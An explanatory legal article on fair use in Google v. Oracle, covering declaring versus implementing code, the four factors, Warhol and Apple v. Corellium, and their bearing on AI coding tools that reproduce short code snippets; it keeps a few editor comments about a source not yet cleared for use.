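# Fair use in Google v. Oracle and the reproduction of short code snippets by AI tools

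## Interfaces, copyright in code, and the fair use test

The United States Supreme Court decided the copyright case *Google LLC v. Oracle America, Inc.* on 5 April 2021. Google had copied about 11,500 lines of code from Oracle's Java SE software platform into Android, its operating system for phones. The Court held, by six votes to two, that this was fair use, a defence in American copyright law that excuses some copying without the owner's permission. The copied lines were unusual, and the outcome is hard to understand without knowing what they do.

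### One line of Java

A programming platform comes with a library of ready-made tasks, such as sorting a list or reading a file, that programmers can call from their own code. The names and formats they use to call these tasks make up an application programming interface, or API. In Java, which Sun Microsystems developed in the 1990s, a ready-made task is called a "method". Sun grouped related methods into classes and related classes into packages. By 2008, Java SE had 166 packages, about 3,000 classes and more than 30,000 methods, according to a 2018 opinion of the Federal Circuit, the appeals court that ruled twice on the case. The opinion appears in Google's *Appendix* (2019) to its Supreme Court petition.

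One of the smallest methods returns the larger of two whole numbers. It sits in a class called `Math`, inside a package called `java.lang`, and it opens like this:

```java
public static int max(int a, int b)
```

This line, Snippet A, is declaring code, which names a method, states what inputs it expects and what type of output it gives, and places it in the API's organization. `public` means that any program may use the method. `static` means that a programmer can use it without first creating an object of the class `Math`. The first `int` is the type of the result, a whole number, and `max` is the method's name. The brackets hold two whole-number inputs, called `a` and `b` inside the method. `Math` also has methods called `max` for other types of number, and the types in the brackets determine which one runs.

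Nothing in Snippet A compares anything. The comparison happens in the implementing code, the step-by-step instructions that follow the declaration between braces. One way to write them is:

```java
{
    if (a > b) return a;
    else return b;
}
```

A programmer who wants the larger of 4 and 6 types a call, `Math.max(4, 6)`, or in full `java.lang.Math.max(4, 6)`, rather than either of these pieces. The Java software looks for a declaration with that name and those input types, puts 4 in place of `a` and 6 in place of `b`, and runs the instructions in the braces. Since 4 is not greater than 6, the method returns 6. The programmer needs to know the method's name, its inputs and where it is located. She doesn't need to know the code between the braces, which is much longer and more complicated in most methods.

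Suppose a second company builds its own system and writes the comparison differently, say as `return a > b ? a : b;`. Programs that contain `Math.max(4, 6)` still work there. If the company also renames the method `larger` and moves it to a class called `Numbers`, the method works just as well, but old programs that call `Math.max` no longer run, and programmers who know the Java names have to learn new ones. Developers use the term reimplementation for keeping the old declarations while writing new implementing code, which Google did with 37 of Java's packages.

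The Java language is separate from the library. Anyone may write in the language without permission, and by the time of the second appeal Google and Oracle agreed that doing so requires 62 classes in three packages. They also agreed that anyone who uses the language can write a new library for it. The dispute was over the declarations that Google copied and Sun's arrangement of them, which the courts called the API's "structure, sequence, and organization".

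### What copyright protects in a program

Section 102(a) of the Copyright Act, in the U.S. Code's *Title 17—Copyrights*, protects original works of authorship fixed in a tangible medium, such as paper or a disk. The originality standard is low, and the House committee that reported the 1976 Act explained that it does not require novelty, ingenuity or aesthetic merit. The committee also counted computer programs as "literary works", a category that does not depend on literary quality. The committee included them only to the extent that they contain the programmer's own expression of ideas, as distinct from the ideas themselves.

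Section 102(b) explicitly excludes from copyright "any idea, procedure, process, system, method of operation, concept, principle, or discovery", whatever form the author gives it. *17.4 Copyright—Subject Matter—Ideas and Expression* (2024), a model jury instruction from the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, applies the same rule to facts, such as the names and addresses in a telephone directory.

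The line between idea and expression is harder to draw for a program than for a novel, because code is text that also does something. Nobody can own the idea of returning the larger of two numbers, and a programmer who reads the body of `max`, understands it and writes a fresh version has taken only that idea. Copying somebody's long and inventive sorting routine character for character is different, because the routine contains many choices its author could have made otherwise. Snippet A is harder to classify because somebody chose its text, but it is also what other people use to call the method. The lower courts in *Google v. Oracle* disagreed on whether copyright covers lines like it at all, and the Supreme Court left the question open.

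Owning a copyright is only half of an infringement claim. Under the Ninth Circuit's *17.5 Copyright Infringement—Elements—Ownership and Copying*, the plaintiff has to prove two elements:

- ownership of a valid copyright;
- copying, by the defendant, of original expression from the work.

The formula comes from *Feist*, a 1991 Supreme Court case about a telephone directory, where the Court required "copying of constituent elements of the work that are original". "Copying" here means any of the activities that the Act reserves to the owner. In a 2020 case about a Led Zeppelin song, the Ninth Circuit divided this element into copying itself and "unlawful appropriation".

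An infringement claim over a short piece of code requires both copying and protected expression. Two programmers who independently write `if (a > b) return a;` have not infringed each other's work, even if the lines match exactly, because neither copied the other. A defendant who did copy may have taken only material that copyright never covered. In either case, the claim fails before the court considers fair use.

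### The four factors

Fair use began as a doctrine that judges made, and Congress put it into section 107 of the Act in 1976. The text, also in the U.S. Code's *Title 17—Copyrights*, gives criticism, comment, news reporting, teaching, scholarship and research as examples of purposes that may qualify. It then directs courts to consider four factors:

1. **Purpose and character of the use**, including whether the use is commercial or serves nonprofit education.
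2. **Nature of the copyrighted work.** Courts look at whether the work is factual or creative, and whether its author had published it.
3. **Amount and substantiality of the portion used**, which courts measure against the copyrighted work as a whole. They count how much the defendant took and also ask how important that part was.
4. **Effect of the use on the potential market** for the copyrighted work, or on its value. A court considers the harm this defendant caused and the harm that would follow if many people did the same.

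Judges weigh the four factors rather than tallying them. Under the statute, the factors "shall include" these four, so a court may consider others. The House committee wrote that no generally applicable definition of fair use is possible because each case must be decided on its own facts. It also declined to freeze the doctrine, "especially during a period of rapid technological change". This flexibility helps courts deal with new kinds of copying, but it also makes the outcome hard for lawyers to predict.

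The plaintiff must prove ownership and copying, but fair use is an affirmative defence, and the Ninth Circuit's *17.23 Copyright—Affirmative Defense—Fair Use* places the burden of proving it on the defendant. The standard is a preponderance of the evidence, meaning more likely than not, so the defence fails if the evidence is evenly balanced.

In a fair use case, a jury may decide the underlying facts, such as how many lines the defendant copied or whether the owner lost sales. Whether those facts amount to fair use is a question of law, which an appeals court decides afresh. The Supreme Court confirmed this division in *Google v. Oracle* over the objection of Google, which had already won a jury verdict on fair use. The Court also held that the parties have no right to a jury on the legal question.

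### The lawsuit

Google bought the startup Android, Inc. in 2005 and began talks with Sun the same year about licensing Java for mobile devices. Developers could write Java apps for free. Companies that wanted the API for a competing platform, or inside a device, had to pay and keep their versions compatible so that a program written once would run anywhere. Google wanted phone makers to have the API free of charge and to change the code as they liked. The talks failed partly over that difference. Google's engineers had also tried and failed to create their own API, and the company decided to use Java anyway, "perhaps making enemies along the way". It copied the declaring code for the 37 packages word for word and wrote its own implementing code. Google announced Android in 2007, and the first phones went on sale a year later. Oracle bought Sun in 2010 and sued Google that year for patent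 and copyright infringement.

Each side then won twice in the lower courts. At the first trial, in 2012, the jury rejected the patent claims and found that Google had infringed Oracle's copyright, but it deadlocked on fair use. Judge William Alsup then ruled that copyright did not cover the API packages, so Google won on those, although Oracle kept a judgment on a nine-line routine called rangeCheck. Because the suit had begun with patent claims, the appeal went to the Federal Circuit, which specialises in patents but had to apply Ninth Circuit law on copyright. In *Oracle Am., Inc. v. Google Inc* (2014), the Federal Circuit held that copyright did protect the declaring code and its organisation, reinstated the infringement finding and sent fair use back for another trial. The Supreme Court declined to review that decision in 2015. A second jury found fair use in 2016. In 2018 the Federal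 Circuit reversed again, holding that there was "nothing fair about taking a copyrighted work verbatim" for the same purpose in a competing platform, and ordered a trial on damages.

That trial never took place. The Supreme Court agreed to hear the case in November 2019, postponed the argument from March 2020 and heard it that October, according to the docket of *Google LLC, Petitioner v. Oracle America, Inc* (2019). Justice Stephen Breyer wrote the majority opinion, joined by Chief Justice Roberts and Justices Sotomayor, Kagan, Gorsuch and Kavanaugh. Justice Clarence Thomas dissented, joined by Justice Alito. Justice Barrett, who joined the Court after the argument, took no part.

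The U.S. Copyright Office's *Google LLC v. Oracle Am., Inc* (2021) and the Ninth Circuit's instruction on fair use both report that the Supreme Court assumed, for argument's sake, that copyright covers the declaring code and held that Google made fair use of it as a matter of law. The Court reasoned that Google reimplemented an interface and took only what programmers needed to apply their existing skills in a new and transformative program.

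No court has yet ruled on fair use when an AI coding tool reproduces a snippet of someone else's code word for word, whether one line or a few dozen. Any answer about how far Google v. Oracle applies must therefore draw on the Supreme Court's 2021 reasoning, the rules that can end a claim before fair use arises, and later court decisions about AI.

<!-- Editor: this section does not draw on or cite S2, the reprint of the Supreme Court's opinion. The researcher's note says another copy was refused with an instruction not to look for the opinion elsewhere, and asks for a confirmation I have not seen. The holding comes from S6 and S9, and the Math.max code from general knowledge of Java. Sections 2 to 4 depend on the opinion, so please settle this before they are written. -->

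## What the Court assumed, and why declaring code sits at the edge of copyright

A company that copies someone else's interface can argue that copyright doesn't cover the interface, or that the copying was fair use even if it does. Google made both arguments for a decade. A trial judge accepted the first in 2012. The Supreme Court decided the case on the second in 2021, after assuming "purely for argument's sake" that copyright covered the whole Java API.

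The choice matters to later copiers. If copyright does not cover an interface, anyone may copy it as soon as it is published, and a lawsuit over it ends early. If copyright covers the interface and fair use excuses one company, the next company must still prove fair use on its own facts.

### The first route: no protection at all

In the 2012 order, which Google's appendix reprints, Judge Alsup considered the individual lines before their arrangement. His example was the `max` method. The word `public`, the word `static` and the type of the result each come from a short list of options that the Java language fixes, and each option has a precise effect. Anyone who wants a method that works exactly this way must write the line in that form. Only the names can vary, and the Copyright Office does not register names, titles or short phrases. Alsup concluded that when there is only one way to express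 a function, nobody can own that expression.

Alsup acknowledged that the arrangement was a harder question. Android's versions of the 37 packages had 616 classes and 6,088 methods, compared with 677 and 6,508 in Java, and Google could have grouped the same methods differently without losing any function. Alsup accepted that Sun's grouping was creative and original. But `java.lang.Math.max` is also a command, and a program written with Sun's names stops working if the names or groupings change. He therefore treated the whole tree of names as a "system or method of operation", which section 102(b) excludes from copyright.

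In *Baker v. Selden* (1879), the Supreme Court refused to let the author of a book on bookkeeping use his copyright to stop others from using the accounting system the book explained. An exclusive right in a system had to come from a patent. Alsup was concerned that copyright in a command system would give its owner a longer right than a patent, without the examination a patent requires. He pointed out that a copyright lasts 95 years and a patent 20, and that the Patent Office examines an invention before granting a patent, while the Copyright Office does not test a work for novelty.

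His nearest precedent was *Lotus v. Borland*, decided in 1995 by the First Circuit, the federal appeals court for part of New England. Users controlled Lotus's spreadsheet program, 1-2-3, through 469 commands such as "Copy" and "Print", arranged in more than 50 menus and submenus. They could also save a series of commands as a macro and run it with one keystroke. Borland wrote a rival spreadsheet that copied the commands and their arrangement, but none of Lotus's code, so that 1-2-3 users could switch without learning new commands or rewriting their macros. The trial court found that Lotus had made expressive choices among many possible menu trees. The First Circuit held that the menu commands were nonetheless an unprotected method of operation, which it defined as "the means by which a person operates something", whether a car, a food processor or a computer. A method of operation stays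 unprotected, it said, even if its designer could have chosen differently. The Supreme Court split four to four, which left the First Circuit's decision in place without an opinion.

In 2012, the year of Alsup's order, the Court of Justice of the European Union reached a similar result in *SAS Institute v. World Programming*. World Programming had written its own software to run programs in the language of SAS, a statistics package, without access to SAS's source code. The court held that a program's functionality, programming language and data file formats are not protected expression under the EU's Software Directive. According to a Project DISCO post, the ruling matched American law as it stood before the Federal Circuit's 2014 decision.

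### The Federal Circuit's reasons for protection

The Federal Circuit reversed Alsup in 2014. It thought he had confused whether a work meets the low threshold for protection with whether a particular act of copying infringes. Google conceded that the API was original, so the remaining question was whether the declaring code fell into one of copyright's exclusions. The court rejected each exclusion.

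The Federal Circuit held that protection for the `max` line depends on the choices Sun had when it wrote the line, rather than the choices Google had when it copied the line, which Alsup had considered. Sun could have called the method `Math.maximum` or `Arith.larger`. On the Federal Circuit's view, the line has one possible form only because Sun picked it first, and a form the author freely picked is protectable. The court allowed that three core packages might be different, since a Java programmer can hardly do without them, but Google had not argued the point.

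The Federal Circuit also held that the rule against copyright in short phrases did not exclude the declaring code. It observed that the opening of *A Tale of Two Cities* is a string of short phrases and is still protected, because the test is whether the author combined them creatively. Oracle was claiming 7,000 lines of declaring code (later opinions counted 11,500) rather than any one name, and a Google engineer whom the parties called the company's "Java guru" had conceded that even a single declaration can show creativity.

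The Federal Circuit then turned to the most important argument, which rested on *Lotus*, and distinguished that case on its facts. Borland had copied no code, but Google had copied declaring code word for word. The First Circuit had treated the menu commands as uncreative, but everyone agreed that Sun's declarations were creative. And Google did not need Sun's arrangement to write programs in Java, apart perhaps from those three core packages. The Federal Circuit also thought the *Lotus* rule was too broad. Every program carries out some function, so if function alone put a work outside copyright, Congress's decision to protect programs would mean nothing. The court read section 102(b) as separating an idea from an author's particular expression of it, which stays protected even when it performs a function. Oracle claimed only Sun's particular names and groupings, not the idea of grouping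 methods into classes and packages.

Google also argued that it had to copy the names so that programmers' existing Java code would run on Android. The Federal Circuit held that this was irrelevant to whether copyright protected the names. The question was what constraints Sun faced when it designed the API, and there was no evidence that Sun had to match an earlier program. The court also found the argument puzzling, because Google had designed Android to be incompatible with Java and could point to no existing Java program that ran on it. The court said Google wanted to benefit from programmers already knowing the API. It rejected the related argument that the API had become an industry standard, because a work does not lose its copyright by becoming popular.

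Beyond the question of copyright protection, the court said that Google's wish to use the skills of existing Java programmers might matter to fair use, and that the jury had to settle the facts on fair use first.

### What the assumption left standing

The Supreme Court agreed in 2019 to review both whether copyright protected the API and whether Google's copying was fair use, but the majority decided only the fair use question. *U.S. Supreme Court Upholds Fair Use in Google-Oracle Software Battle*, a guest post on law professor Eric Goldman's blog, describes the holding as based on the premise that the whole API was protected. The Court reversed the Federal Circuit's 2018 ruling on fair use. It left the 2014 ruling on protection unchanged because fair use was enough to decide the case.

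The 2014 ruling therefore still stands, but its reach is limited. The Federal Circuit hears copyright appeals only when a case also involves patents. If a California copyright suit over an interface involved no patents, the appeal would go to the Ninth Circuit, which is free to read its own precedents differently.

Scholars disagree about whether copyright should cover declaring code. Lemley and Samuelson (2021), in *Interfaces and Interoperability After Google v. Oracle*, argue that copyright does not cover interfaces at all. They call the Federal Circuit's decision an aberration from a quarter century of consensus on interoperability, the ability of separately written programs to work together. They also see openness as a way to restore competition in an industry that a few incumbents dominate. Nine professors and scholars of intellectual property supported Oracle in the Supreme Court in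 the *Brief of Amici Curiae Nine Professors and Scholars of Intellectual Property Law* (2020).

The dispute over whether declaring code is an uncopyrightable method of operation is partly about the cost of litigation. A company that relies on fair use needs evidence about its purpose, the nature of what it copied and the owner's market. In Google's case, that meant two jury trials and two appeals before the Supreme Court ruled. A company that argues the code is a method of operation may win on a motion before trial. That difference can decide whether a small firm builds a product that reimplements an interface.

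### Who decides what is fair

Because the Court decided the case on fair use, it also had to settle who decides that question. It kept the rule that juries find the facts and judges decide whether those facts amount to fair use.

The case shows how much this division mattered. Alsup declined to overturn the 2016 verdict for Google. He wrote that Oracle had arguments the other way, but that the jury had stayed "reasonably within the record". He did not ask whether he would have reached the same conclusion himself. In 2018 the Federal Circuit applied the legal test to the facts itself and ruled for Oracle. The Supreme Court adopted the same division as the Federal Circuit but ruled for Google.

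### The second factor

The Court's analysis of the second factor, the nature of the copyrighted work, explains why it considered the declaring code less deserving of protection than most code. The Federal Circuit had earlier described this factor in terms of distance from the core of copyright, with novels close to the core and lists of facts far from it. Programs fall between the two because they have both functional and expressive parts. Where the functional parts are unprotected, for instance because efficiency or an outside requirement dictated them, the Federal Circuit said that programs deserve "a lower degree of protection than more traditional literary works". It was quoting a 1992 Ninth Circuit decision about a rival that had copied Sega's code to learn how to make its own games run on Sega's consoles.

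In 2016, Alsup applied the factor to the Java declarations and held that a jury could reasonably find the declaring code creative enough to qualify for protection but not "highly creative", because functional considerations had shaped it. Sun's engineers had chosen names and groupings that would help programmers find the right method quickly. He also compared a shared set of Java commands to the QWERTY keyboard, which serves typists best when every typewriter has the same one.

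The majority built on both ideas. Tran and Kido's *Google v. Oracle* (2021) sums up its approach as the view that not all code is created equal. The majority excused the copying because it let Java programmers use what they had already learned, which the introduction to *Interfaces and Interoperability After Google v. Oracle* describes as the programmers' investment in learning the declarations. On this reasoning, some of the value of the copied lines came from Sun, which chose the names, but much of it came from the programmers who spent time memorising them.

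Copyrightability and fair use treat an interface's popularity in opposite ways. The Federal Circuit held in 2014 that popularity cannot remove an interface's protection, because its author's choices were free when they were made. Fair use depends on the circumstances at the time of copying, so the years programmers had spent learning Java count in Google's favour. On this reasoning, an interface can be protected when published but become easier to copy lawfully as more people learn it, so the wide adoption its author may want also weakens the author's claim against a later copier.

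### What this means for copied implementing code

Alsup's 2012 order treated a method's implementation as the protected expression and its specification as the idea behind it. Google took the same position in the 2014 appeal. Its lawyer told the court that Google had spent two and a half years writing its implementing code from scratch, and did not dispute that that code was copyrightable.

Neither route helps a company that copies implementing code the way it helps one that copies declarations. The company cannot call the body of a method a "method of operation", because others operate the method through its declaration and its call. It also cannot rely on the reason that persuaded the Supreme Court, that Google was letting programmers use skills they already had. Programmers call a method without reading its body, so they never had to learn that code.

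Not every line of implementing code sits near the core of copyright. In *Computer Associates v. Altai* (1992), the Second Circuit described how courts compare programs: they remove the parts that efficiency or outside requirements dictated, along with the parts already in the public domain, and protect what remains. As Alsup noticed, a more efficient routine comes closer to the idea itself, so an inefficient version may be easier to protect. A defendant who copied a routine can argue that there were few sensible ways to write it, which leaves little to own, and this argument grows stronger as the copied passage gets shorter.

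How the second factor applies to implementing code therefore depends on the particular routine. It favors the copyright holder if the routine is a long sorting algorithm with many design choices, and the copier if it is a loop that any competent programmer would write the same way. Courts weigh this factor with the others, so it does not decide either case alone.

<!-- Editor: this section, like the last, does not draw on or cite S2, the reprint of the Supreme Court's opinion. The note in section 1 about the refused copy and the instruction not to look for the opinion elsewhere is still unanswered, and nothing in this request confirms that S2 may be used. As a result the majority's premise-by-premise argument on factor two, and Justice Thomas's reply to it, are missing from this section; the factor-two passages rest on the lower-court opinions in S3 and on S4 and S10. If S2 is cleared, or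 another copy is supplied, that part should be written in. The description of SAS v. World Programming beyond S7's sentence, and of the Federal Circuit's jurisdiction, comes from general knowledge. -->

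## When reusing code counts as a new purpose

The first factor concerns what Google did with the code it took. Judges applying it focus mostly on whether the use was transformative, a word that doesn't appear in section 107. The term comes from a 1990 article by Pierre Leval, a federal judge. The Supreme Court adopted it in *Campbell v. Acuff-Rose Music* (1994), a case about the rap group 2 Live Crew's version of Roy Orbison's song "Oh, Pretty Woman". The Court defined a transformative use as one that "adds something new, with a further purpose or different character". Parody can qualify because a parodist has to imitate a song to make fun of it.

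Google's copying looks nothing like parody, because Sun's declarations do the same job in Android that they did in Java.

### From the same function to a new purpose

In the Supreme Court's *Google LLC v. Oracle America, Inc.* (2021), Justice Breyer conceded that Google had copied the lines of code exactly, and partly for the reason Sun had written them, which was to let programmers call up code that performs a task. He went further because almost every unauthorised use of a program shares the original's function, so if that were enough to defeat the defence, there would be very little fair use of software. A teacher who copies a program for a class, or a researcher who copies one to study it, still runs it, and it still does what its author built it to do.

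So Breyer described Google's purpose more specifically. Sun had created the API for desktops and laptops. Google was building a platform for smartphones, which have small batteries and features such as GPS, and wrote new implementing code to suit them. The jury heard that Google took only the parts of the API that would be useful on a phone, and that it took them so Java programmers could call those tasks without learning a new system. About six million programmers had already spent considerable time learning and using Java. Breyer called Android a "highly creative and innovative tool" for them and said that Google's use fitted copyright's constitutional aim of promoting progress.

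He called this reimplementation, a term from a brief by the R Street Institute, a think tank, and others. The majority relied on trial testimony that the practice helps software develop. One witness said that programs can work together only if their developers agree on an interface, so an app that shows a movie has to use the API of the device it runs on. Another said that changing an API's labels breaks existing software or forces developers to learn new ones. Witnesses also testified that companies commonly reuse APIs, that Sun had used existing interfaces when it created Java, and that Sun's executives expected to benefit from wider use of the language, including on smartphones.

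The point about programs working together is weak support for Google, because the Federal Circuit had found that Google designed Android to be incompatible with Java. The point about programmers' skills is much stronger, and most of the argument depends on it. The evidence of industry custom also helps Google, since it suggests that Sun's own engineers would have recognised what Google was doing.

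That custom had a condition, though. In his 2016 order upholding the jury's verdict in *Oracle America, Inc. v. Google Inc.* (N.D. Cal.), Judge Alsup referred to an understanding that reimplementing an API library was legitimate as long as the copier duplicated only the declaring code and supplied its own implementing code. That understanding doesn't help anyone who copies the body of a method.

### Commercial motive and bad faith

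Android had produced more than $42 billion in revenue by 2015, and nobody disputed that Google's use was commercial. The Supreme Court counted this against Google but did not treat it as decisive on the first fair use factor. Breyer wrote that a non-commercial use clearly helps the copier, but that many common fair uses make money. Section 107 lists news reporting as an example of fair use, and most newspapers are businesses. Breyer gave Google's profits less weight because he thought reimplementation was so clearly transformative.

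Oracle also argued that Google had acted in bad faith by copying the code after asking for a licence and failing to get one, and that this weighed heavily against fair use. Breyer doubted that bad faith has any place in the analysis and quoted Leval's remark that copyright "is not a privilege reserved for the well-behaved". But he held only that bad faith could not change the result in this case, where the other factors favoured Google and the jury had found for Google on hotly contested evidence. A company that asks for a licence and then copies without one can therefore still win on fair use, though a judge in a closer case might hold the request against it.

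### The dissent's objection

In his dissent at the Supreme Court, Justice Thomas argued that both parts of the factor strongly favoured Oracle. Google had earned $18 billion from Android in 2015 alone, and he thought commercial use on that scale weighed heavily, perhaps decisively, against it. His main complaint was about the word "transformative". Section 107 gives examples such as criticism, teaching and research, and he thought moving Java code from larger computers to smaller ones resembled none of them. He argued that Google had used the code for the same purpose as Oracle, and had copied it to avoid writing its own rather than to teach or to work out how to make a compatible system.

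Thomas accused the majority of redefining transformative use of code as use that helps others "create new products". Under that definition, he argued, a studio could film a novel without permission, because the film is a new product and lets other people make reviews, merchandise and highlight reels. A writer could also pirate Microsoft Word, because he can use it to write new manuscripts. Neither is fair use, so Thomas thought the definition was wrong.

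He traced the mistake to confusing transformative works with derivative works. A derivative work recasts or adapts an earlier one, as a film adapts a novel, and section 106(2) gives the copyright owner the right to prepare derivative works. In Thomas's view, a work that serves the same purpose in a new setting is derivative, and calling it transformative takes away a right that Congress expressly granted the owner. He thought the majority's reasoning would undermine protection for so many products that he read the holding as a "good-for-declaring-code-only precedent".

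The majority can answer the Word example more easily. The pirate takes a whole working program and uses it for the same purpose Microsoft sells it for. He writes no code of his own, and he doesn't need a free copy to use skills he already has. The film is harder because a film-maker adds a great deal of new expression and might copy only what the film needs. She might also choose the novel for the same reason Google chose Java, because millions of people already know it. Breyer mentioned unauthorised films only in his discussion of market harm. Part of the difference must come from the second factor, since code is functional and a novel isn't, but the majority's account of "purpose" alone doesn't explain why Google wins and the film-maker loses.

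### What *Warhol* requires

Two years later the Court took up the first factor again in a case about a photograph. Lynn Goldsmith photographed the musician Prince in 1981, and in 1984 *Vanity Fair* paid her $400 to let an artist use the portrait once as a reference. The artist, Andy Warhol, also made 15 other works from it, which Goldsmith learned about only in 2016. After Prince died that year, the Andy Warhol Foundation licensed one of them, an orange silkscreen, to the publisher Condé Nast for the cover of a commemorative magazine. The foundation received $10,000 and Goldsmith received nothing.

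In *Andy Warhol Foundation for Visual Arts, Inc. v. Goldsmith* (2023), seven Supreme Court justices held that the first fair use factor favoured Goldsmith. Justice Sotomayor's majority opinion covered only the foundation's 2016 licence, not Warhol's making of the works. Goldsmith also licensed pictures of Prince to magazines for stories about him, and *People* had paid her $1,000 for one in its own tribute issue. The two uses therefore had substantially the same purpose, and the foundation's was commercial. Sotomayor wrote that when both are true, the factor will probably weigh against the copier "absent some other justification for copying".

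Sotomayor used "justification" to mean, in part, a reason for taking this work in particular. A parodist has one because she needs the song she is mocking. A satirist who mocks society in general could do it in other ways, so she has to explain the borrowing. Warhol's paintings of Campbell's soup cans are also justified, because they use a label everyone knew to comment on consumer culture, and a painting of a label doesn't advertise soup. The foundation said the Prince portraits commented on celebrity, but it never claimed that they commented on Goldsmith's photograph. Warhol hadn't chosen the photograph, which came from Goldsmith's agency. Sotomayor wrote that copying it might have been helpful, but that many musicians would find it helpful to sample a song and many film-makers to make a sequel.

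The justices also disagreed about what they had decided in 2021. Justice Kagan, who had joined Breyer's opinion, dissented with Chief Justice Roberts. She noted that Breyer had used a Warhol-style painting as his example of a transformative use, and wrote that the 2021 Court "would have told this one to go back to school". Sotomayor, who had also joined Breyer's opinion, answered in footnotes. She argued that Google won the first factor because it used Sun's code in a distinct computing environment and had a justification for doing so. The justification was that programs need shared interfaces to communicate, and programmers need reimplementation to use the skills they have. She denied that the 2021 Court had treated a use as transformative merely because it was innovative or because a judge saw it as creative progress.

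*Warhol* formally restates *Google v. Oracle*, and Sotomayor said she was applying the same concepts, but in practice it limits how much the earlier case helps copiers. Law professor Glynn Lunney says the 2021 decision approved a broader and more flexible approach to fair use, but cautions that it might apply only to software or even only to its own facts. After *Warhol*, a defendant who quotes Breyer on new products and progress also has to explain why the copying was necessary. The Court also accepted much of Thomas's argument about derivative works. In an opinion that Thomas and Alito joined, Sotomayor held that a transformative use has to change the original by more than a derivative work would, since otherwise the owner's right to make adaptations would mean little.

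A remaining difficulty is that the need for copying depends on how a court describes its purpose. Google did not need Sun's declarations to build a phone operating system. Breyer accepted that Google could in principle have written its own, and Thomas pointed out that Apple and Microsoft had. Google needed Sun's lines only if its purpose was to build a system on which Java programmers could use what they already knew. The foundation similarly described its purpose as showing Prince as an icon, but Sotomayor replied that this more specific purpose was still to illustrate a magazine about Prince with a portrait of him. One plausible difference between the cases is that millions of programmers had learned Sun's exact names before Google copied them, so the connection between Google's purpose and those lines did not depend on Google's own account of its aims. The magazine cover had no comparable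 connection to Goldsmith's photograph.

### *Apple v. Corellium*

The Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, applied the first factor to software in *Apple Inc. v. Corellium, Inc.* (2023), ten days before *Warhol*. Corellium sold a product called CORSEC, which creates a virtual iPhone on a computer that Apple didn't make. Apple lets anyone download iOS, the iPhone's operating system, for free. CORSEC unpacks the iOS file, changes parts of it so that it runs on other hardware, and adds tools for security researchers. Researchers can pause running processes, alter the kernel (the core of the operating system), watch the requests that apps make to the system, and save a copy of the device's state so that they can run different tests from the same starting point. The virtual phone can't make calls, send texts, take photos or use the App Store.

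Corellium charged between $575 and $6,000 a month for the cloud version of CORSEC, and the premium on-premises version started at $300,000. Apple had offered about $23 million for Corellium, but the companies could not agree on a price, and Apple sued in 2019. It argued that CORSEC merely offered iOS in a different medium and that Corellium had copied all of it.

The court held that copying iOS was fair use. CORSEC was transformative because it furthered scientific progress by allowing security research into important operating systems. In *Apple v. Corellium out*, law professor Rebecca Tushnet (2023) highlighted the judges' statement that a transformative use does not require "unanimity of purpose" or a new work entirely distinct from the old one. According to Public Knowledge, an advocacy group, the court also found that Corellium's borrowing was necessary to its purpose. The judges sent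 Apple's claims about its icons and wallpapers, and about contributory infringement, back to the trial court.

Apple asked for a rehearing based on *Warhol*. Its *reply in support of rehearing en banc* (2023) disputed that commercial distribution of iOS could still count as transformative after that decision. The Eleventh Circuit (2023) denied the petition the day Apple filed the reply. The panel said *Warhol* did not change its conclusion that CORSEC was "moderately transformative" or its overall balance of the factors, and no judge asked for a vote on rehearing by the full court.

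The opinion is unpublished, so it does not bind later panels, and the Eleventh Circuit covers Florida, Georgia and Alabama rather than California, where many software companies are based. It is still useful because Corellium, unlike Google, copied implementing code, and copied all of it. But Corellium's argument on purpose was easier than Google's in one respect. Researchers looking for flaws in iOS need iOS itself, just as a book reviewer has to quote the book. A substitute written by Corellium would not have contained Apple's bugs.

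### A test for copied lines

These rulings suggest asking whether the copier of any code needed those particular lines to achieve a new purpose. It helps to state the purpose first without mentioning the lines. If the purpose is "to sort a list," it isn't new, because the original author had the same one. The next step is to consider whether newly written code would have served the copier equally well.

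A company that wants Java programmers to use the commands they already know on a new device needs to copy Sun's declaration of the `max` method, but not Sun's instructions for comparing the numbers.

Suppose a programmer copies a forty-line routine for reading dates into an app she sells, because other people have already tested it and she has a deadline. Under *Warhol* the first factor probably goes against her, since the routine does the same job in her app as in the original and she could have written another. If she prints the same forty lines in an article that explains a bug in them, she needs those lines, because readers can't see the bug in different code. The Supreme Court recognised in *Warhol* that the same copying may be fair for one purpose and not for another. Justice Gorsuch, concurring, gave the example of the orange silkscreen, which the foundation might well be free to show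 in a non-profit museum or print in a commercial book about twentieth-century art.

Compatibility is a less clear reason. A programmer may need her routine to produce exactly the same output as an old program so that customers can open their old files. She can usually achieve this by writing her own code. She needs the original code's text only if something outside her control depends on it, such as a device that connects only when it receives a particular string of characters.

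"Need" in this test means more than convenience but less than indispensability, and the courts have not set an exact threshold. Google met the standard even though it could have written different declarations, because it would have had difficulty attracting programmers without Sun's. Someone who asks an AI coding tool for a working routine and accepts whatever it produces will find it hard to argue that she needed those particular lines.

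A copier who fails the test can still win on fair use. Sotomayor noted that straight copying can be fair if the copier's case on market harm is strong enough to outweigh a weak case on purpose.

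## How much was copied, and the harm to Oracle's market

After accepting that Google copied for a new purpose, Justice Breyer weighed how much it copied and how the copying affected Oracle's business. Under the third factor, courts compare the portion used with "the copyrighted work as a whole". The judges agreed that Google had copied about 11,500 lines but disagreed about what counted as the whole work, and their totals differed by a factor of roughly 250.

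### Choosing the denominator

The U.S. Supreme Court (2021) majority measured Google's copying against the whole Java API and against its declaring code alone. The 11,500 copied lines were 0.4 per cent of the API's 2.86 million lines, which include implementing code. But they were virtually all the declaring code a programmer needs to call the tasks in the 37 packages, and Breyer conceded that this was a large amount.

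In his dissent, Justice Thomas argued that the amount copied should be measured against the declaring code alone. He considered copying substantial if it could substitute for the original or for a version the owner might license to others. Because the declarations had attracted programmers to Java, he thought copying them let Android replace licensed Java on phones, even though Google did not copy the millions of lines of implementing code.

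| Google's copying measured against | Size of the whole | Google's share |
|---|---|---|
| All code in the Java API | 2.86 million lines | 0.4% |
| Packages in Java SE in 2008 | 166 packages | 22% |
| Declaring code of the 37 packages | about 11,500 lines | nearly 100% |

The middle row is only a rough measure because packages vary in size, but it helps show that the share copied depends on what it is measured against.

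Breyer chose the largest denominator partly because the declarations are "inseparably bound" to the implementing code. This isn't a strong reason, since Google did separate them when it kept the declarations and wrote the rest itself. He also reasoned that Google copied the lines because programmers already knew them, and that it was building a different system for a different kind of computer. Both points concern why Google copied, and they would be just as true if Java had been a tenth of the size and Google's share had been 4 per cent. The 0.4 per cent figure therefore matters less to the argument than its fame suggests, because a judge has a reason to look at the whole library only if they accept Google's purpose.

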